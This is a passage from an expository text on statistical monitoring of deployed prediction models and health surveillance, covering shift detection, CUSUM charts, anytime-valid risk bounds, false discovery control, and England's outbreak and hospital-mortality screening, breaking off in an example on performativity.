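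When outcomes are available, software can also report which kind of shift has occurred. *What Changed?* (2026) describes a monitor that does this. It made no errors in its reported tests, but took 500 to 1,650 records to respond. A faster monitor needed 34 to 51 records on one stream with a strong change.

### What input monitoring is good for

Input monitoring is most useful for catching faults in the data pipeline before any outcomes arrive. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a credit score that treats more than two recent credit enquiries as a sign of high risk. If a new lender enters the market and checks everybody's record for its advertising, every customer gains an enquiry and many seem riskier, although nothing about them has changed. The score would then overstate many customers' risk, although du Pisanie and colleagues set such cases aside as measurement problems and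 suggest that they don't affect the model's accuracy. The bank could wait 12 months for repayment data to show the error, while a monitor of the enquiry counts could raise an alarm within days.

A hospital can also use alarms to decide when to pay to collect outcomes. If radiologists have to reread X-rays to check a model, Kore and colleagues suggest doing so when the inputs have drifted. This saves money, but a hospital that checks only after alarms would miss a shift in the relation between inputs and outcomes if the inputs themselves stayed the same, so it also needs some checks on a fixed schedule.

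Rabanser and colleagues propose first checking the records that the classifier test rates as least like the reference data. If the method is wrong about many of them, the shift is probably harmful. They could judge this by labelling only a hundredth to a thousandth of the images in the full sample. But the error rate among these records is a poor guide to the overall error rate, which has to be estimated from a random sample of all the new cases.

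## Tracking errors when outcomes are late or scarce

With outcomes for a random sample of new cases, software can track a method's errors directly. The quantity that matters is the current risk, the expected loss on the cases now arriving. Small rises are seldom worth acting on, so someone sets a tolerance, and the monitor should raise an alarm only when

risk now > risk at validation + tolerance.

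Suppose the flu clinic treats every patient with a fever as having flu and everyone else as free of it. In the reference data, this rule was wrong for 90 feverish patients without flu and 10 flu patients without a fever, an error rate of 10%. When the second virus replaces half the flu cases, the error rate rises to 14%. If the clinic sends samples from 100 randomly chosen patients a week to a laboratory, it should find about 10 errors a week before the change and 14 after it. The weekly count has a standard deviation of about 3, so a single week's count is weak evidence of a change.

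### Why repeating a 5% test fails

If the clinic tested each week's sample at the 5% level and nothing had changed, its chance of at least one false alarm within k weeks would be 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which is 40% after 10 weeks and 93% after a year.

Testing all the outcomes collected so far, instead of only the latest week's, lowers the chance of a false alarm because successive tests share most of their data. But the chance in the first year is still about 30%, and it keeps rising toward 100% as testing continues. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated this with up to 1,000 yes-or-no observations and an ordinary bound with a 10% error rate. The false alarm rate stayed within 10% when they checked the bound once, at a sample size fixed in advance. When they rechecked it as data came in, the share of runs with at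 least one false alarm soon passed 10%.

The clinic could divide its 5% among the weeks. If week k's share is proportional to 1/k², the test in week 52 has to use a level of about 1 in 90,000. Halving the level every week is worse, because the evidence required then grows as fast as the evidence collected. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that their intervals stopped narrowing when they used halving. Both corrections are stricter than necessary because they don't account for how much data the tests share.

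### The cumulative-sum chart

Factories have long used control charts to notice when a machine drifts out of adjustment. The cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the excess errors from week to week:

Sₖ = max(0, Sₖ₋₁ + xₖ − a), with an alarm when Sₖ > h.

Here xₖ is the number of errors in week k, and a is an allowance, usually set halfway between the normal count and a count worth detecting. If 10 errors are normal and 13 are worth detecting, a is 11.5. The table uses a threshold h of 12, and the second virus arrives in week 4.

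| Week | Errors among 100 patients | Errors minus 11.5 | Sum S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | −2.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 12 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 8 | −3.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 14 | +2.5 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 15 | +3.5 | 6.0 |
| 6 | 12 | +0.5 | 6.5 |
| 7 | 15 | +3.5 | 10.0 |
| 8 | 14 | +2.5 | 12.5 (alarm) |

A 5% test on a single week would need at least 16 errors to signal, so it would have missed all of these weeks. The chart detects the change because it adds up the evidence from five moderately bad weeks. It also keeps the sum from falling below zero, because otherwise a good year could push the sum so low that a new failure would take much longer to detect.

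Every such chart raises a false alarm eventually, and the threshold determines how often. These averages assume that the weekly counts follow a bell curve:

| Threshold h | Average time to a false alarm | Average time to detect a rise to 14 errors |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 118 weeks | 4.3 weeks |
| 12 | 335 weeks | 5.5 weeks |
| 15 | 930 weeks | 6.7 weeks |

Each increase of 3 adds a little over a week to the delay and almost triples the time between false alarms. A rule that treated each week separately and gave a false alarm every 335 weeks would take about nine weeks to detect the virus. Real error counts are slightly lopsided, so false alarms would come somewhat sooner than the table shows. A hospital group with a chart for each of 100 clinics would get a false alarm every few weeks.

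The chart is also set up as if the 10% rate from validation were exact, but an estimate from 1,000 patients has a margin of error of about two percentage points. If the true rate had been 11.5% all along, the chart with a threshold of 12 would raise an alarm about twice a year even though nothing had changed.

### A guarantee that holds at every check

Podkopaev and Ramdas allow for uncertainty in both the old risk and the new one, and limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm. Their monitor works for any loss with a known minimum and maximum, such as one that is 0 for a correct answer and 1 for an error.

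1. Calculate an upper bound U on the original risk. If the average loss on n validation cases is R₀, then U = R₀ + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) is too low with probability at most δ. For 2,000 cases and δ = 2.5%, the margin is √(3.69/4,000), or about 0.03. An observed error rate of 10% therefore gives an upper bound of 13%.
2. Add the tolerance. With five percentage points, the alarm line is at 18%.
3. As outcomes arrive, calculate a lower bound L on the running risk, which is the average risk over all cases since the method went into use. The probability that L is ever too high, at any check, must be at most 2.5%.
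4. Raise an alarm when L is above the alarm line.

If the true running risk never exceeds the original risk plus the tolerance, a false alarm can occur only when one of the two bounds is wrong. The chance of that is at most 5%, however long the monitor runs and however often someone checks it.

The margin in the first step comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any losses between 0 and 1, so the margin is wider than necessary when most losses are 0. Bounds that adapt to the spread of the losses are tighter. In one of Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations, such a bound had a margin of about 0.025 with only 1,000 validation cases.

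A bet shows how a statement can hold at every check. A gambler starts with $1 and bets on each new case that the error rate is above 18%. An error multiplies her money by 1.667 and a correct answer multiplies it by 0.854. If the error rate is exactly 18%, the average factor is 1, so she can't expect to gain, and if it is lower, she can expect to lose. In either case, Ville's inequality, which Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026) state in *E-valuator*, implies that her chance of ever reaching $40 is at most 1 in 40, or 2.5%. If she does reach $40, the software can reject the claim that the error rate is 18% or less. With a true error rate of 30%, she gets there after about 90 cases.

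The software obtains a lower bound by playing this game against every possible error rate and keeping the rates it has not yet rejected. The betting version assumes that the risk stays constant after deployment. Podkopaev and Ramdas use a related bound for risks that drift.

In a test on a network that reads handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points, moving the digit sideways or up and down consistently set off the monitor's alarm. Blurring the image or drawing a zigzag over it did not consistently do so. Moving the digit is arguably the mildest of the three distortions to a person, so someone judging by eye would probably have worried about the wrong images.

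### When the failure comes late

The running risk responds slowly to a failure after a long good period. Suppose the clinic's error rate is 10% for two years and then jumps to 30%. The average over the whole period takes another 16 months to reach 18%, and the monitor would be delayed that long even if every risk were known exactly.

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, test whether the risk exceeds a fixed limit at any single time. The gambler can lose nearly all her money while the risk is below the limit. After 100 cases at an error rate of 10%, her dollar has typically shrunk to a hundredth of a cent. Timans and colleagues avoid this by adjusting her bets to past results, so that she bets nothing while the average error so far is below the limit. But if that average covers the whole history, she starts betting again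 only when the running risk exceeds the limit, which may be long after the current risk does. They therefore also use an average of only recent cases, such as the last 50. This speeds up detection, but they warn that it also makes false alarms more likely.

*The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (Cao, 2026) uses the same reset as the CUSUM chart. Whenever the gambler has less than $1, the software tops her up to $1 before the next bet. With unlimited top-ups she will eventually reach any target by luck, so the guarantee covers only a limited period. The chance of a false alarm in the first m cases is at most m/A, where A is the target. Keeping that chance to at most 5% over 100,000 cases requires a target of $2 million. She would reach this about 340 cases after the error rate jumps to 30%, whether the jump comes in the first week or the third year. The reset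 therefore delays the alarm by about 250 cases if the method fails on its first day, but brings it forward by many months if the method fails later.

### Adding predicted outcomes to a few true ones

All of these monitors need true outcomes, which may require a laboratory test or an expert's time. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* combines a few true outcomes with many that another model has predicted. The estimate of the risk is

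R = ηP_N + (T_n − ηP_n).

T_n is the method's average loss on n cases with true outcomes. P_n is its average loss on the same cases, computed from predicted outcomes, and P_N is the same average over N other cases that have only predictions. The weight η controls how much the estimate relies on the predictions.

Suppose η is 1 and the clinic's rule is wrong for 12% of 1,500 patients according to the predicted outcomes. The laboratory tests 100 other patients and finds that the rule is wrong for 17 of them, whereas it would be wrong for 14 according to the predictions. The predictions therefore understate the error rate by three percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 12% + (17% − 14%) = 15%.

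On average P_N and P_n are equal, so they cancel and leave the true risk, however bad the predictions are. Good predictions make the estimate more precise. If the predicted and true outcomes disagree for only 5% of patients about whether the rule was wrong, the standard error at a true risk of 15% falls from 3.6 to about 2.4 percentage points. Without predictions, the clinic would need more than twice as many laboratory tests for the same precision.

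The monitor uses this estimate in the bounds of Podkopaev and Ramdas and keeps their guarantee on false alarms. The guarantee, which the paper calls assumption-free, holds whatever the quality of the predictions, but it requires the cases with known true outcomes to be a random sample of those arriving.

In the experiments, each step supplied one true outcome and 15 predicted ones, and the monitors were allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm.

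| Task | Risk crosses the limit | Alarm with true outcomes only | Alarm with predictions added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying increasingly noisy images | step 600 | about step 800 | about step 760 |
| Language model answering harder questions | step 280 | about step 530 | about step 500 |

The delay fell by 20% for the images and 12% for the questions, a modest gain from 15 times as many cases. One reason is that the corrected estimate can fall below 0 or rise above 1, and the bounds have to allow for this wider range. Better predictions help more. When GPT-4.1 predicted the outcomes for the questions and the software adjusted η as it ran, the alarm came at step 450 on average, a delay of 170 steps, which is about a third less than with true outcomes alone.

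### Monitoring with no outcomes at all

Many early detectors needed outcomes at the time of detection, which *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) calls a major restriction because they are usually unavailable then. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, do without new outcomes entirely. They train a second model on past data to predict, from the inputs, how large the method's error will be. Their software flags cases whose predicted error is above a cutoff, and uses the fact that

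share of cases with large errors ≥ share flagged − share flagged by mistake.

The software can count the flagged cases, but without their outcomes it can't determine which ones it flagged by mistake. Amoukou and colleagues therefore use the share of mistaken flags in the validation data and assume that the average share since deployment is no higher.

In the flu clinic, the only sensible flag is a fever, because the rule is wrong for half of the feverish patients and hardly any others. In the reference data, 18% of patients had a fever and the rule was right about half of them, so the share flagged by mistake was 9%. Subtracting 9% from the share with a fever gives the supposed minimum error rate:

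| Situation | Patients with a fever | Supposed minimum error rate | True error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference data | 18% | 9% | 10% |
| Another virus displaces half the flu | 18% | 9% | 14% |
| Local doctors refer more feverish patients | 36% | 27% | 19% |
| An epidemic doubles the flu | 26% | 17% | 10% |

With the second virus, the minimum is correct but too low to reveal the problem. In the other two situations, the minimum is above the true rate because the rule gets twice as many feverish patients right as before. The epidemic would set off an alarm at any limit below 17%, even though the rule is no worse than before.

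Inputs alone can't show whether the assumption holds, because they don't reveal how many flags are mistakes. The first two rows have the same inputs, but the share flagged by mistake is 9% in one and 4.5% in the other. Another monitor could assume that each disease keeps its usual symptoms, as *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) does. Under this assumption, the epidemic's fever rate of 26% implies a flu rate of 20%, which is correct. With the extra referrals, a fever rate of 36% implies a flu rate of 32.5%, but the true rate is 19%. Choosing between the two assumptions requires knowing why more patients have a fever.

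Amoukou and colleagues don't claim that their assumption always holds exactly, but they found only small violations in realistic data. Their flags were also better than the clinic's, since they chose cutoffs at which fewer than 20% of flagged cases were mistakes. In their largest natural test, they trained models to predict income from 2014 census data in each American state and Puerto Rico, then applied each model to the other places and to later years. The monitor detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and only 1.9% of its alarms were false. A version that averaged the predicted errors detected 1%. Because the monitor missed about half of the harmful shifts, the absence of an alarm was only weak evidence that no harmful shift had occurred.

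Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, replace the second model with the monitored model's own uncertainty, measured as 1 minus the probability it gives its top answer. They designed the monitor for models that keep adjusting to new inputs, and it detected one that had collapsed into giving every image the same answer. Their assumption is weaker because errors the monitor misses can offset cases it flags by mistake.

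Schirmer and colleagues had the true outcomes for their test images, so they could check both assumptions. The assumption behind Amoukou and colleagues' monitor failed when the loss recorded only whether a prediction was right or wrong. Schirmer and colleagues' own assumption held in most tests, but it failed throughout when the noise was severe and the model did not adjust itself. They acknowledge that checking it requires a stream of cases with known outcomes, which the monitor was meant to work without. In the prediction-powered experiment with noisy images, their monitor raised no alarm in the period tested.

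### Spending a limited labelling budget

A company that can afford to check only a few outcomes has to decide which cases to check and when. Suppose it can pay for one outcome per 100 cases and spaces the checks evenly. The gambler with the reset needs 340 outcomes to detect a jump to 30%, so collecting them would take 34,000 cases.

It's faster to save the budget for suspicious periods. A rule can check a case now and then, and start checking every case once it finds more errors than expected. But if the method fails just after a check, the rule can't respond until the next one. Cao proves that when outcomes are scarce, no rule that relies only on past outcomes can avoid this wait. Any such rule's worst-case delay is at least roughly the time needed to gather evidence plus 1/b cases, where b is the share of cases the budget covers. For the company, this is 340 + 100 cases. It isn't known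 whether any such rule can reach this minimum.

The inputs are available without requesting outcomes, so they can shorten the wait. Cao's trigger compares the average inputs in each block of cases with the reference data. If they have shifted, it requests every outcome in the next block. Alarms are based only on the outcomes. Because the trigger requests outcomes for the whole block, not just for the odd-looking cases, the error rate among the checked cases is a fair estimate of the current risk.

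Cao tested this on a model that predicts income from census data. The model came from California, where its error rate was 17.1%. The inputs in Washington, DC, and South Dakota differed from California's by similar amounts, but the error rate fell to 14.9% in DC and rose to 27.8% in South Dakota. With a budget of 1%, the input trigger detected harmful shifts like South Dakota's after 1,063 to 2,030 cases on average. The best of three rules based on past outcomes took about 3.5 times as long, and with a budget of 0.2% it took more than 12 times as long.

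When Cao raised the error rate without changing the inputs, the input trigger failed to detect the change within 200,000 cases in 153 of 500 runs, even with the 1% budget. Combined with a rule based on past outcomes, it detected the change in every run, after 9,614 cases on average.

The other weakness is that the trigger can request too many outcomes. In DC, where the model had become more accurate, it requested more than 99.7% of them. The budget applied only while the inputs looked like California's. A company with a fixed number of reviewers would also need a firm cap, which would bring back some of the delay. The company could also update the reference inputs after a thorough check finds no harm, so that it doesn't keep investigating the same shift.

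### Why the newest figures mislead

Bias arises when defaults come in before repayments, even if you pay to obtain every outcome. Suppose a lender issues 1,000 one-year loans in January, all to people its method expects to repay, so each default is an error. Over the year, 5% of the borrowers default at an even rate, and the others finish repaying in December.

At the end of June, the lender knows of 25 defaults and no completed repayments. The error rate is 100% among loans with a known outcome and 2.5% among all 1,000 loans. The second figure is half the true rate because it counts every unfinished loan as a success. In a chart of error rates by month of issue, the newest loans would look much worse than they are under the first calculation and much better under the second.

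Late outcomes can bias even a monitor with a guarantee against false alarms. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method can take outcomes in delayed batches, but if defaults enter the running average months before the repayments from the same group, the average will be too high. The lender could remove the bias by waiting until every loan in a group has finished, but the newest usable figure would then be a year old.

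The lender could also scale up the early count. If half of all defaults usually occur by June, it would double 2.5% to estimate 5%. This works as long as the timing stays the same. In a recession, the same 50 borrowers might all default by June, and the lender would estimate a default rate of 10%. The estimate would also be wrong if staff had called struggling borrowers and prevented some of the defaults.

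It is often safer to monitor an earlier outcome, such as default within six months. The lender then learns every loan's outcome at the same age and can compare each group of loans with earlier groups. A control chart or an anytime-valid test can use these figures without scaling. The lender must still track the full-year rate separately, because a change that affected only months seven to twelve would not alter the six-month rate.

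## Limiting false alarms across many data series

A lender that watches one series of loans can live with a false alarm every few years. A public-health agency may run the same kind of test on thousands of series. Suppose it checks 2,000 of them every week, and each unchanged series has a 0.5% chance of setting off a false alarm. Two series have really changed, and the test catches 80% of changes. The agency can then expect

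false alarms: 1,998 × 0.005 ≈ 10

real alarms: 2 × 0.8 = 1.6

so only about 14% of its alarms are real.

The table shows how that share depends on the limit and on the number of real changes, assuming that the test statistic follows a bell curve and that every change shifts it by the same amount, about 3.4 standard deviations.

| Chance of a false alarm per series | False alarms a week | Changes caught | Share of alarms that are real, 2 changes | Share of alarms that are real, 20 changes |
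|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 96% | 2% | 16% |
| 0.5% | 10 | 80% | 14% | 62% |
| 0.1% | 2 | 63% | 39% | 86% |
| 0.01% | 0.2 | 38% | 79% | 97% |
| 0.0025% | 0.05 | 26% | 91% | 99% |

The agency can choose the software's setting but not how many outbreaks occur. The same software at the same setting could therefore seem reliable in a year with many outbreaks and nearly useless in a year with few.

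Published ratings can also contain false alarms. *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2012) describes HealthGrades, an American company that gave hospitals one star or five if their results fell outside the middle 90% of what chance would produce. Between 10% and 15% of hospitals got one star, and as many got five. Chance alone would put 5% at each end, so between a third and a half of these hospitals probably did not deserve their rating.

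### Stricter limits and the false discovery rate

The simplest remedy is to set a stricter limit for each series. The Bonferroni correction, shown in the last row of the table, divides 5% by the 2,000 series, which keeps the chance of any false alarm in a week to 5%. *An Algorithm for Early Outbreak Detection in Multiple Data Streams* warns that this correction can be extremely conservative when an agency runs many control charts. In the table's example, it would miss about three-quarters of the changes in the week they occur.

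An agency that expects some real changes may not mind a few false alarms, as long as they are a small share of the total. The false discovery rate is the expected share of alarms that are false. Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published a way to control it in 1995. For m tests and a target rate q:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the p-value in position i with the limit i × q/m.
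3. Find the last position at which the p-value is within its limit.
4. Raise an alarm for that series and for every series above it in the list.

With ten series and a target of 10%, the limits go up in steps of 0.01:

| Position | p-value | Limit | Within its limit? | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.02 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 0.034 | 0.03 | no | yes |
| 4 | 0.038 | 0.04 | yes | yes |
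| 5 | 0.21 | 0.05 | no | no |

The other five p-values exceed their limits. The third series gets an alarm even though its p-value exceeds its limit, because the fourth p-value is within its own limit. A Bonferroni correction at 10% would have raised an alarm only for the first series.

The procedure adapts its limit to the number of real changes. If 20 of the 2,000 series had changed, the limit would be about 1 in 1,500, which would catch 58% of them. If only one series stood out, it would have to reach 1 in 20,000 to set off an alarm. But a hospital could set off an alarm one month and not the next with the same result, because other hospitals' results had changed. Spiegelhalter and colleagues found such changing limits hard to justify to a general audience.

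The 10% is also an average over many weeks, and it assumes that the tests are independent or related only in certain ways. A week without alarms counts as 0% false in that average. If nothing changes in 51 weeks of the year, the procedure will still raise false alarms in about five of them. If the remaining week has one real alarm, about five of the year's six alarms are false.

Online versions of the procedure avoid this by applying one running limit to all the tests they ever run. In a simple version, the significance levels used so far may add up to no more than 0.10 times the number of alarms so far, with zero alarms counted as one. The limit therefore starts at 0.10 and rises by 0.10 with every alarm after the first. If the tests are independent, a rule of this kind can hold the false discovery rate at 10% however long it runs.

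The drawback is that the monitor becomes very strict in quiet periods. If it spread half of the account's initial 0.10 evenly over a year of 104,000 tests, each test would have a significance level of about 1 in 2 million, and the monitor would catch only 7% of the changes in the first table. With two real changes every week, alarms would keep adding to the account, but the level would still settle at about 1 in 33,000, and the monitor would catch 28% of changes in their first week.

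### When series vary more than the model allows

All of these procedures need correct p-values, but real counts often vary more than the Poisson distribution allows. In *Automated Biosurveillance Data from England and Wales, 1991–2011* (2013), Enki, Noufaily and colleagues examined 20 years of laboratory reports on 3,303 types of organism. Of the 2,254 types they could model, 59% were overdispersed, meaning that their variance was greater than their mean. Infections come in clusters, and some laboratories send their reports in batches, which adds spikes to the weekly counts.

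Suppose the variance of a weekly count is φ times its mean. A 1-in-1,000 limit calculated from the Poisson model lies 3.09 Poisson standard deviations above the mean, but only 3.09/√φ actual standard deviations above it. Ordinary weeks then cross the limit about once in 70 if φ is 2, and once in 16 if φ is 4. An agency with 2,000 such series would expect 2 false alarms a week but get 29 if φ is 2 and 122 if φ is 4.

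The correction is to estimate the extra variation and widen the limits. For a group of hospitals, the software first gives each one a z-score, z = (y − t)/s, where y is its result, t the average for all hospitals and s the standard error expected from chance. Then φ is the average of z². Hospitals with real problems would inflate this average and so help to hide themselves. Spiegelhalter and colleagues therefore pull in the extremes first, for example by replacing the highest tenth of the z-scores with the value at the 90th percentile, and the lowest tenth with the value at the 10th. There are two ways to use the result:

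multiplicative: z = (y − t) / (s√φ)

additive: z = (y − t) / √(s² + τ²)

The multiplicative version widens every hospital's limits by the same factor. The additive version assumes that hospitals' true levels differ with a standard deviation of τ, even when nothing is wrong. Spiegelhalter and colleagues applied both to deaths among emergency patients at 168 English hospital trusts, organizations that each run one or more hospitals. With the values they estimated, the upper 1-in-1,000 limits work out as follows:

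| Expected deaths in a quarter | No correction | Multiplicative | Additive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 246 | 297 | 283 |
| 800 | 890 | 984 | 1,084 |

The additive version is stricter on small trusts and more lenient on large ones. Of the two corrections, only the additive one left Mid Staffordshire, a trust where investigators later found serious failures of care, outside its limit. Spiegelhalter and colleagues generally prefer the additive version because it usually fits better. Differences between large hospitals don't shrink toward zero as patient numbers grow, as they would if chance were the only cause.

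Either correction can conceal bad care, because the extra variation may come from real differences in quality as well as from differences in patients that the analysis failed to adjust for. If a fifth of hospitals were doing badly, the software would treat much of the gap between them and the rest as normal. Better adjustment for patients' risk reduces this problem. In simulations, *Accuracy of site benchmarking in clinical quality registries of varying size* found that such adjustment raised the AUROC for identifying outlying sites from about 0.8 to 0.9 when the outcome was fairly common. Every method did poorly when sites had few patients.

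### Pooling related series

Monitoring also requires an estimate of each series' normal level, and a short history gives a poor one. In 2004 the British government set every English trust a target for reducing infections with MRSA, a bacterium that resists many antibiotics, based on the trust's count for 2003–04. The Taunton and Somerset trust had 23 cases that year, after 37 the year before. It then had 40, 41 and 38 cases and missed its target each time. Those counts were close to the earlier 37 and look like a sharp deterioration only when compared with 23.

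Partial pooling moves each series' own average part of the way toward the average of all of them:

estimated level = B × own average + (1 − B) × overall average, with B = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the readings within one hospital and n is the number of past readings. Suppose σ = 1, τ = 0.5 and n = 2, so that B is one-third. If a hospital's two readings average 1.2 below the national figure, its estimated level is 0.4 below that figure. If the software used the hospital's own average as the estimate, the hospital's next reading would have a 1.7% chance of crossing a limit meant to be crossed by 1 in 1,000 readings, even with no change in care. Pooling reduces that chance to 0.2%, which is still double the intended rate because the hospital's true level remains uncertain.

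Pooling works less well for hospitals that really are unusual. If this hospital was truly 1.2 better than average, its pooled limit is 0.8 too high, and its care could get noticeably worse before triggering an alarm. Pooling also assumes that the series behave alike, so an agency should check this before pooling a children's hospital with general ones.

Agencies can also pool the new data. *An Improved EWMA-Based Method for Outbreak Detection in Multiple Regions* adds up disease counts from neighboring regions before testing each region, and controls the false discovery rate instead of the average time between false alarms. Pooling helps detect an outbreak that crosses regional borders, but it can dilute the signal of an outbreak confined to one region.

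### Outbreak detection in England

England and Wales have run automated outbreak detection since the early 1990s. Every weekend the software scans the past week's laboratory reports for organisms with unusually high counts. Farrington, Andrews and colleagues (1996), in *A Statistical Algorithm for the Early Detection of Outbreaks of Infectious Disease*, introduced the original algorithm. Enki, Garthwaite and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks*, set out its steps:

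1. Take the counts for this week of the year and the three weeks on either side of it, in each of the past five years. This gives 35 counts from the same season.
2. Fit a regression in which the logarithm of the expected count follows a straight line over time and the variance is φ times the mean. Leave out the trend if it is not significant at the 5% level.
3. Give less weight to past weeks with high counts, which may have been outbreaks, and fit again.
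4. Calculate the expected count μ for the current week and a limit U that an ordinary week should exceed 0.5% of the time.
5. Score the current count y as X = (y − μ)/(U − μ). Flag the organism if X is at least 1 and there have been at least five cases in four weeks.

The limit allows for overdispersion and for the uncertainty v (a variance) in the expected count:

U = μ × [1 + (2/3) × 2.58 × √(φμ + v) / μ]^(3/2).

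The formula uses these powers because a Poisson count raised to the power 2/3 is nearly symmetric. If μ = 20, φ = 2 and v = 4, the limit is 39 cases. It would be 33 if the software assumed a Poisson distribution and an exactly known mean. With the limit at 39, a week with 45 cases would score 1.29.

The software ranks the flagged organisms by score, and epidemiologists decide which to investigate. *Practical usage of computer-supported outbreak detection in five European countries* (Hulth, Andrews and colleagues, 2010) reports that the English system typically flagged 5 to 20 organisms a week. The system found outbreaks, particularly of salmonella, that nobody had otherwise identified, but false signals and late reports limited its usefulness.

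Noufaily, Enki and colleagues (2012), in *An Improved Algorithm for Outbreak Detection in Multiple Surveillance Systems*, traced the false alarms mainly to the first and third steps. The first step used only 35 counts, too few to estimate a trend and a variance well. The third step gave less weight to any week more than one standard deviation above expectation, but about one ordinary week in six is that high by chance. Reducing the weight of so many normal weeks made the expected count and the variance too low, so the limit was also too low.

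The new version uses all the weeks of the past five years, with a separate seasonal effect for each of ten parts of the year. It reduces a week's weight only if the week's residual exceeds 2.58 standard deviations. It always includes the trend, because otherwise the expected count could jump from one week to the next as the trend gained or lost statistical significance. One variant calculates the limit from a negative binomial distribution, which allows for the long upper tail of real counts.

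To compare the versions, Enki and colleagues needed series with known outbreaks. They split each organism's real history into ordinary counts and excess cases, moved the excess forward by a year, and added it back. This left 959 organisms with enough cases to test.

| | Original | New, negative binomial | New, quasi-Poisson |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 1.63% | 0.76% | 0.87% |
| False alarms a week across 959 organisms | about 16 | about 7 | about 8 |
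| Outbreaks detected | 57% | 51% | 53% |

The weekly numbers are the rates multiplied by 959. The false-positive rates for the two new versions follow the paper's results section; its conclusion swaps them. Even the better version's false-positive rate exceeds the nominal 0.5%, and false positives were much more frequent for common organisms. For outbreaks of 11 weeks or more that every version found, the average delay rose from 1.3 weeks to more than 2.4.

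Enki and colleagues judged that the drop in false alarms outweighed these losses, and the new versions did better on a combined score. That score depends on the weight given to a missed outbreak relative to a false alarm, and the original scored higher in weeks with outbreaks. The ranking was the same under two other scoring rules, but all three rules favor methods that are cautious about declaring an outbreak. The test series came from a model much like the algorithms themselves, so the comparison gives little evidence about how a different kind of detector would do.

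England adopted the negative binomial version. *Timely detection of outbreaks of infectious diseases* (REF 2021), which the developers' own university wrote for a national research assessment, reports that in December 2013 this version was the first to flag a dysentery outbreak in North London that reached 52 cases. The agency never adopted false-discovery control. Noufaily and colleagues thought it reasonable to keep the 0.5% limit and the ranking, since epidemiologists can start at the top of the list. This works if they have time to reach the real outbreaks, however far down the list those are.

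### Screening England's hospitals

By 2012, England's healthcare regulator was monitoring deaths in about 1,200 groups of patients, such as those admitted with a stroke, at each of 160 trusts, for a total of nearly 200,000 possible data series.

Spiegelhalter and colleagues describe how the regulator put the data series on one scale. If a trust has O deaths when E were expected, its score is z = 2(√O − √E). With four expected deaths, 16 actual deaths give a score of 4 and one death gives −2. The simpler (O − E)/√E would give 6 and −1.5, which exaggerates high counts. The software then corrects the scores for overdispersion in one of two ways. It can compare a trust with its own past, using the pooled baseline, but this can't detect a trust that has always been bad. It can also compare a trust with all the others, but this may miss a good one that is getting worse.

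Next, the software accumulates the corrected scores with a CUSUM chart like the flu clinic's:

Sₖ = max(0, Sₖ₋₁ + 2(zₖ − 1)).

A trust that stays two standard deviations above its expected level adds 2 to its sum each period. Under the regulator's earlier thresholds of 3 for a warning and 5 for an alarm, it would get a warning in the second period and an alarm in the third. The regulator later converted the sums to p-values. Keeping false discoveries below 10% usually led to a p-value limit near 0.001, so the regulator fixed the limit at 0.001, which was easier to explain.

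With 200,000 unchanged series, that limit would produce about 200 false alarms at each check. The regulator got about 30 alarms a quarter, partly because it combined groups with few patients. Chance alone would produce 30 alarms from 30,000 unchanged series, so the number of alarms alone doesn't show that most were real.

Staff therefore checked each alarm for recording errors and unusual mixes of patients before contacting the trust. There were 85 alarms in the year from August 2007, including some from a separate system at Imperial College London, and staff pursued 42 of them. In 2009–10, about 30% of alarms led a hospital to adopt an improvement plan. That share is a rough guide to how many alarms were useful, though a hospital can also find something to improve after a false alarm. Review can delay action on a real problem. The Mid Staffordshire trust had set off alarms for several conditions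 since mid-2007 and repeatedly blamed the way it coded its records. The regulator began investigating in March 2008 and found sustained excess deaths.

Following up alarms can't show how many problems the software misses. Under an earlier scheme for choosing which trusts to inspect, inspectors therefore also checked a random sample of the trusts it had not selected. In 2006 they found that 26% of the standards they checked at high-risk trusts were not being met, although the trusts had declared that they were, compared with 13% at the randomly chosen trusts. The screening was clearly better than chance, but it selected only a tenth of trusts. If those rates applied throughout, about four-fifths of the problems were at trusts it had not selected.

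The regulator's later screening tool did worse. Griffiths, Beaussier and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Monitoring?*, compared the tool's risk scores with the ratings trusts received after detailed inspections, and found that the scores did not predict the ratings. The regulator was planning to rely more on such tools because of budget cuts. The finding concerns overall ratings, so it doesn't settle how well the charts of deaths detect a problem in one group of patients.

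## When acting on the output changes the outcome

A risk score can also disagree with later results because somebody acted on it. If a hospital gets a warning about its stroke deaths and improves its care, deaths fall and the warning looks mistaken. Researchers call it performativity when a method's output changes the outcome it predicts. A monitor that only compares predictions with outcomes can then count a warning that worked as an error.

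### Two rounds of automatic recalibration

Each patient has two possible outcomes, Y(0) without treatment and Y(1) with it. Each equals 1 if the patient has a heart attack and 0 if they don't. Nobody ever sees both outcomes for the same patient.

Suppose a model correctly estimates that 1,000 patients each have a 30% risk of a heart attack without treatment. The hospital treats everyone who scores above 20%, and the treatment halves the risk. After each round, the software recalibrates by rescaling the scores to match the observed frequency of heart attacks.

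| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 30% | 15% |
| Does the hospital treat these patients? | Yes | No |
| What the score is meant to estimate | P(Y(0) = 1) = 30% | P(Y(0) = 1) = 30% |
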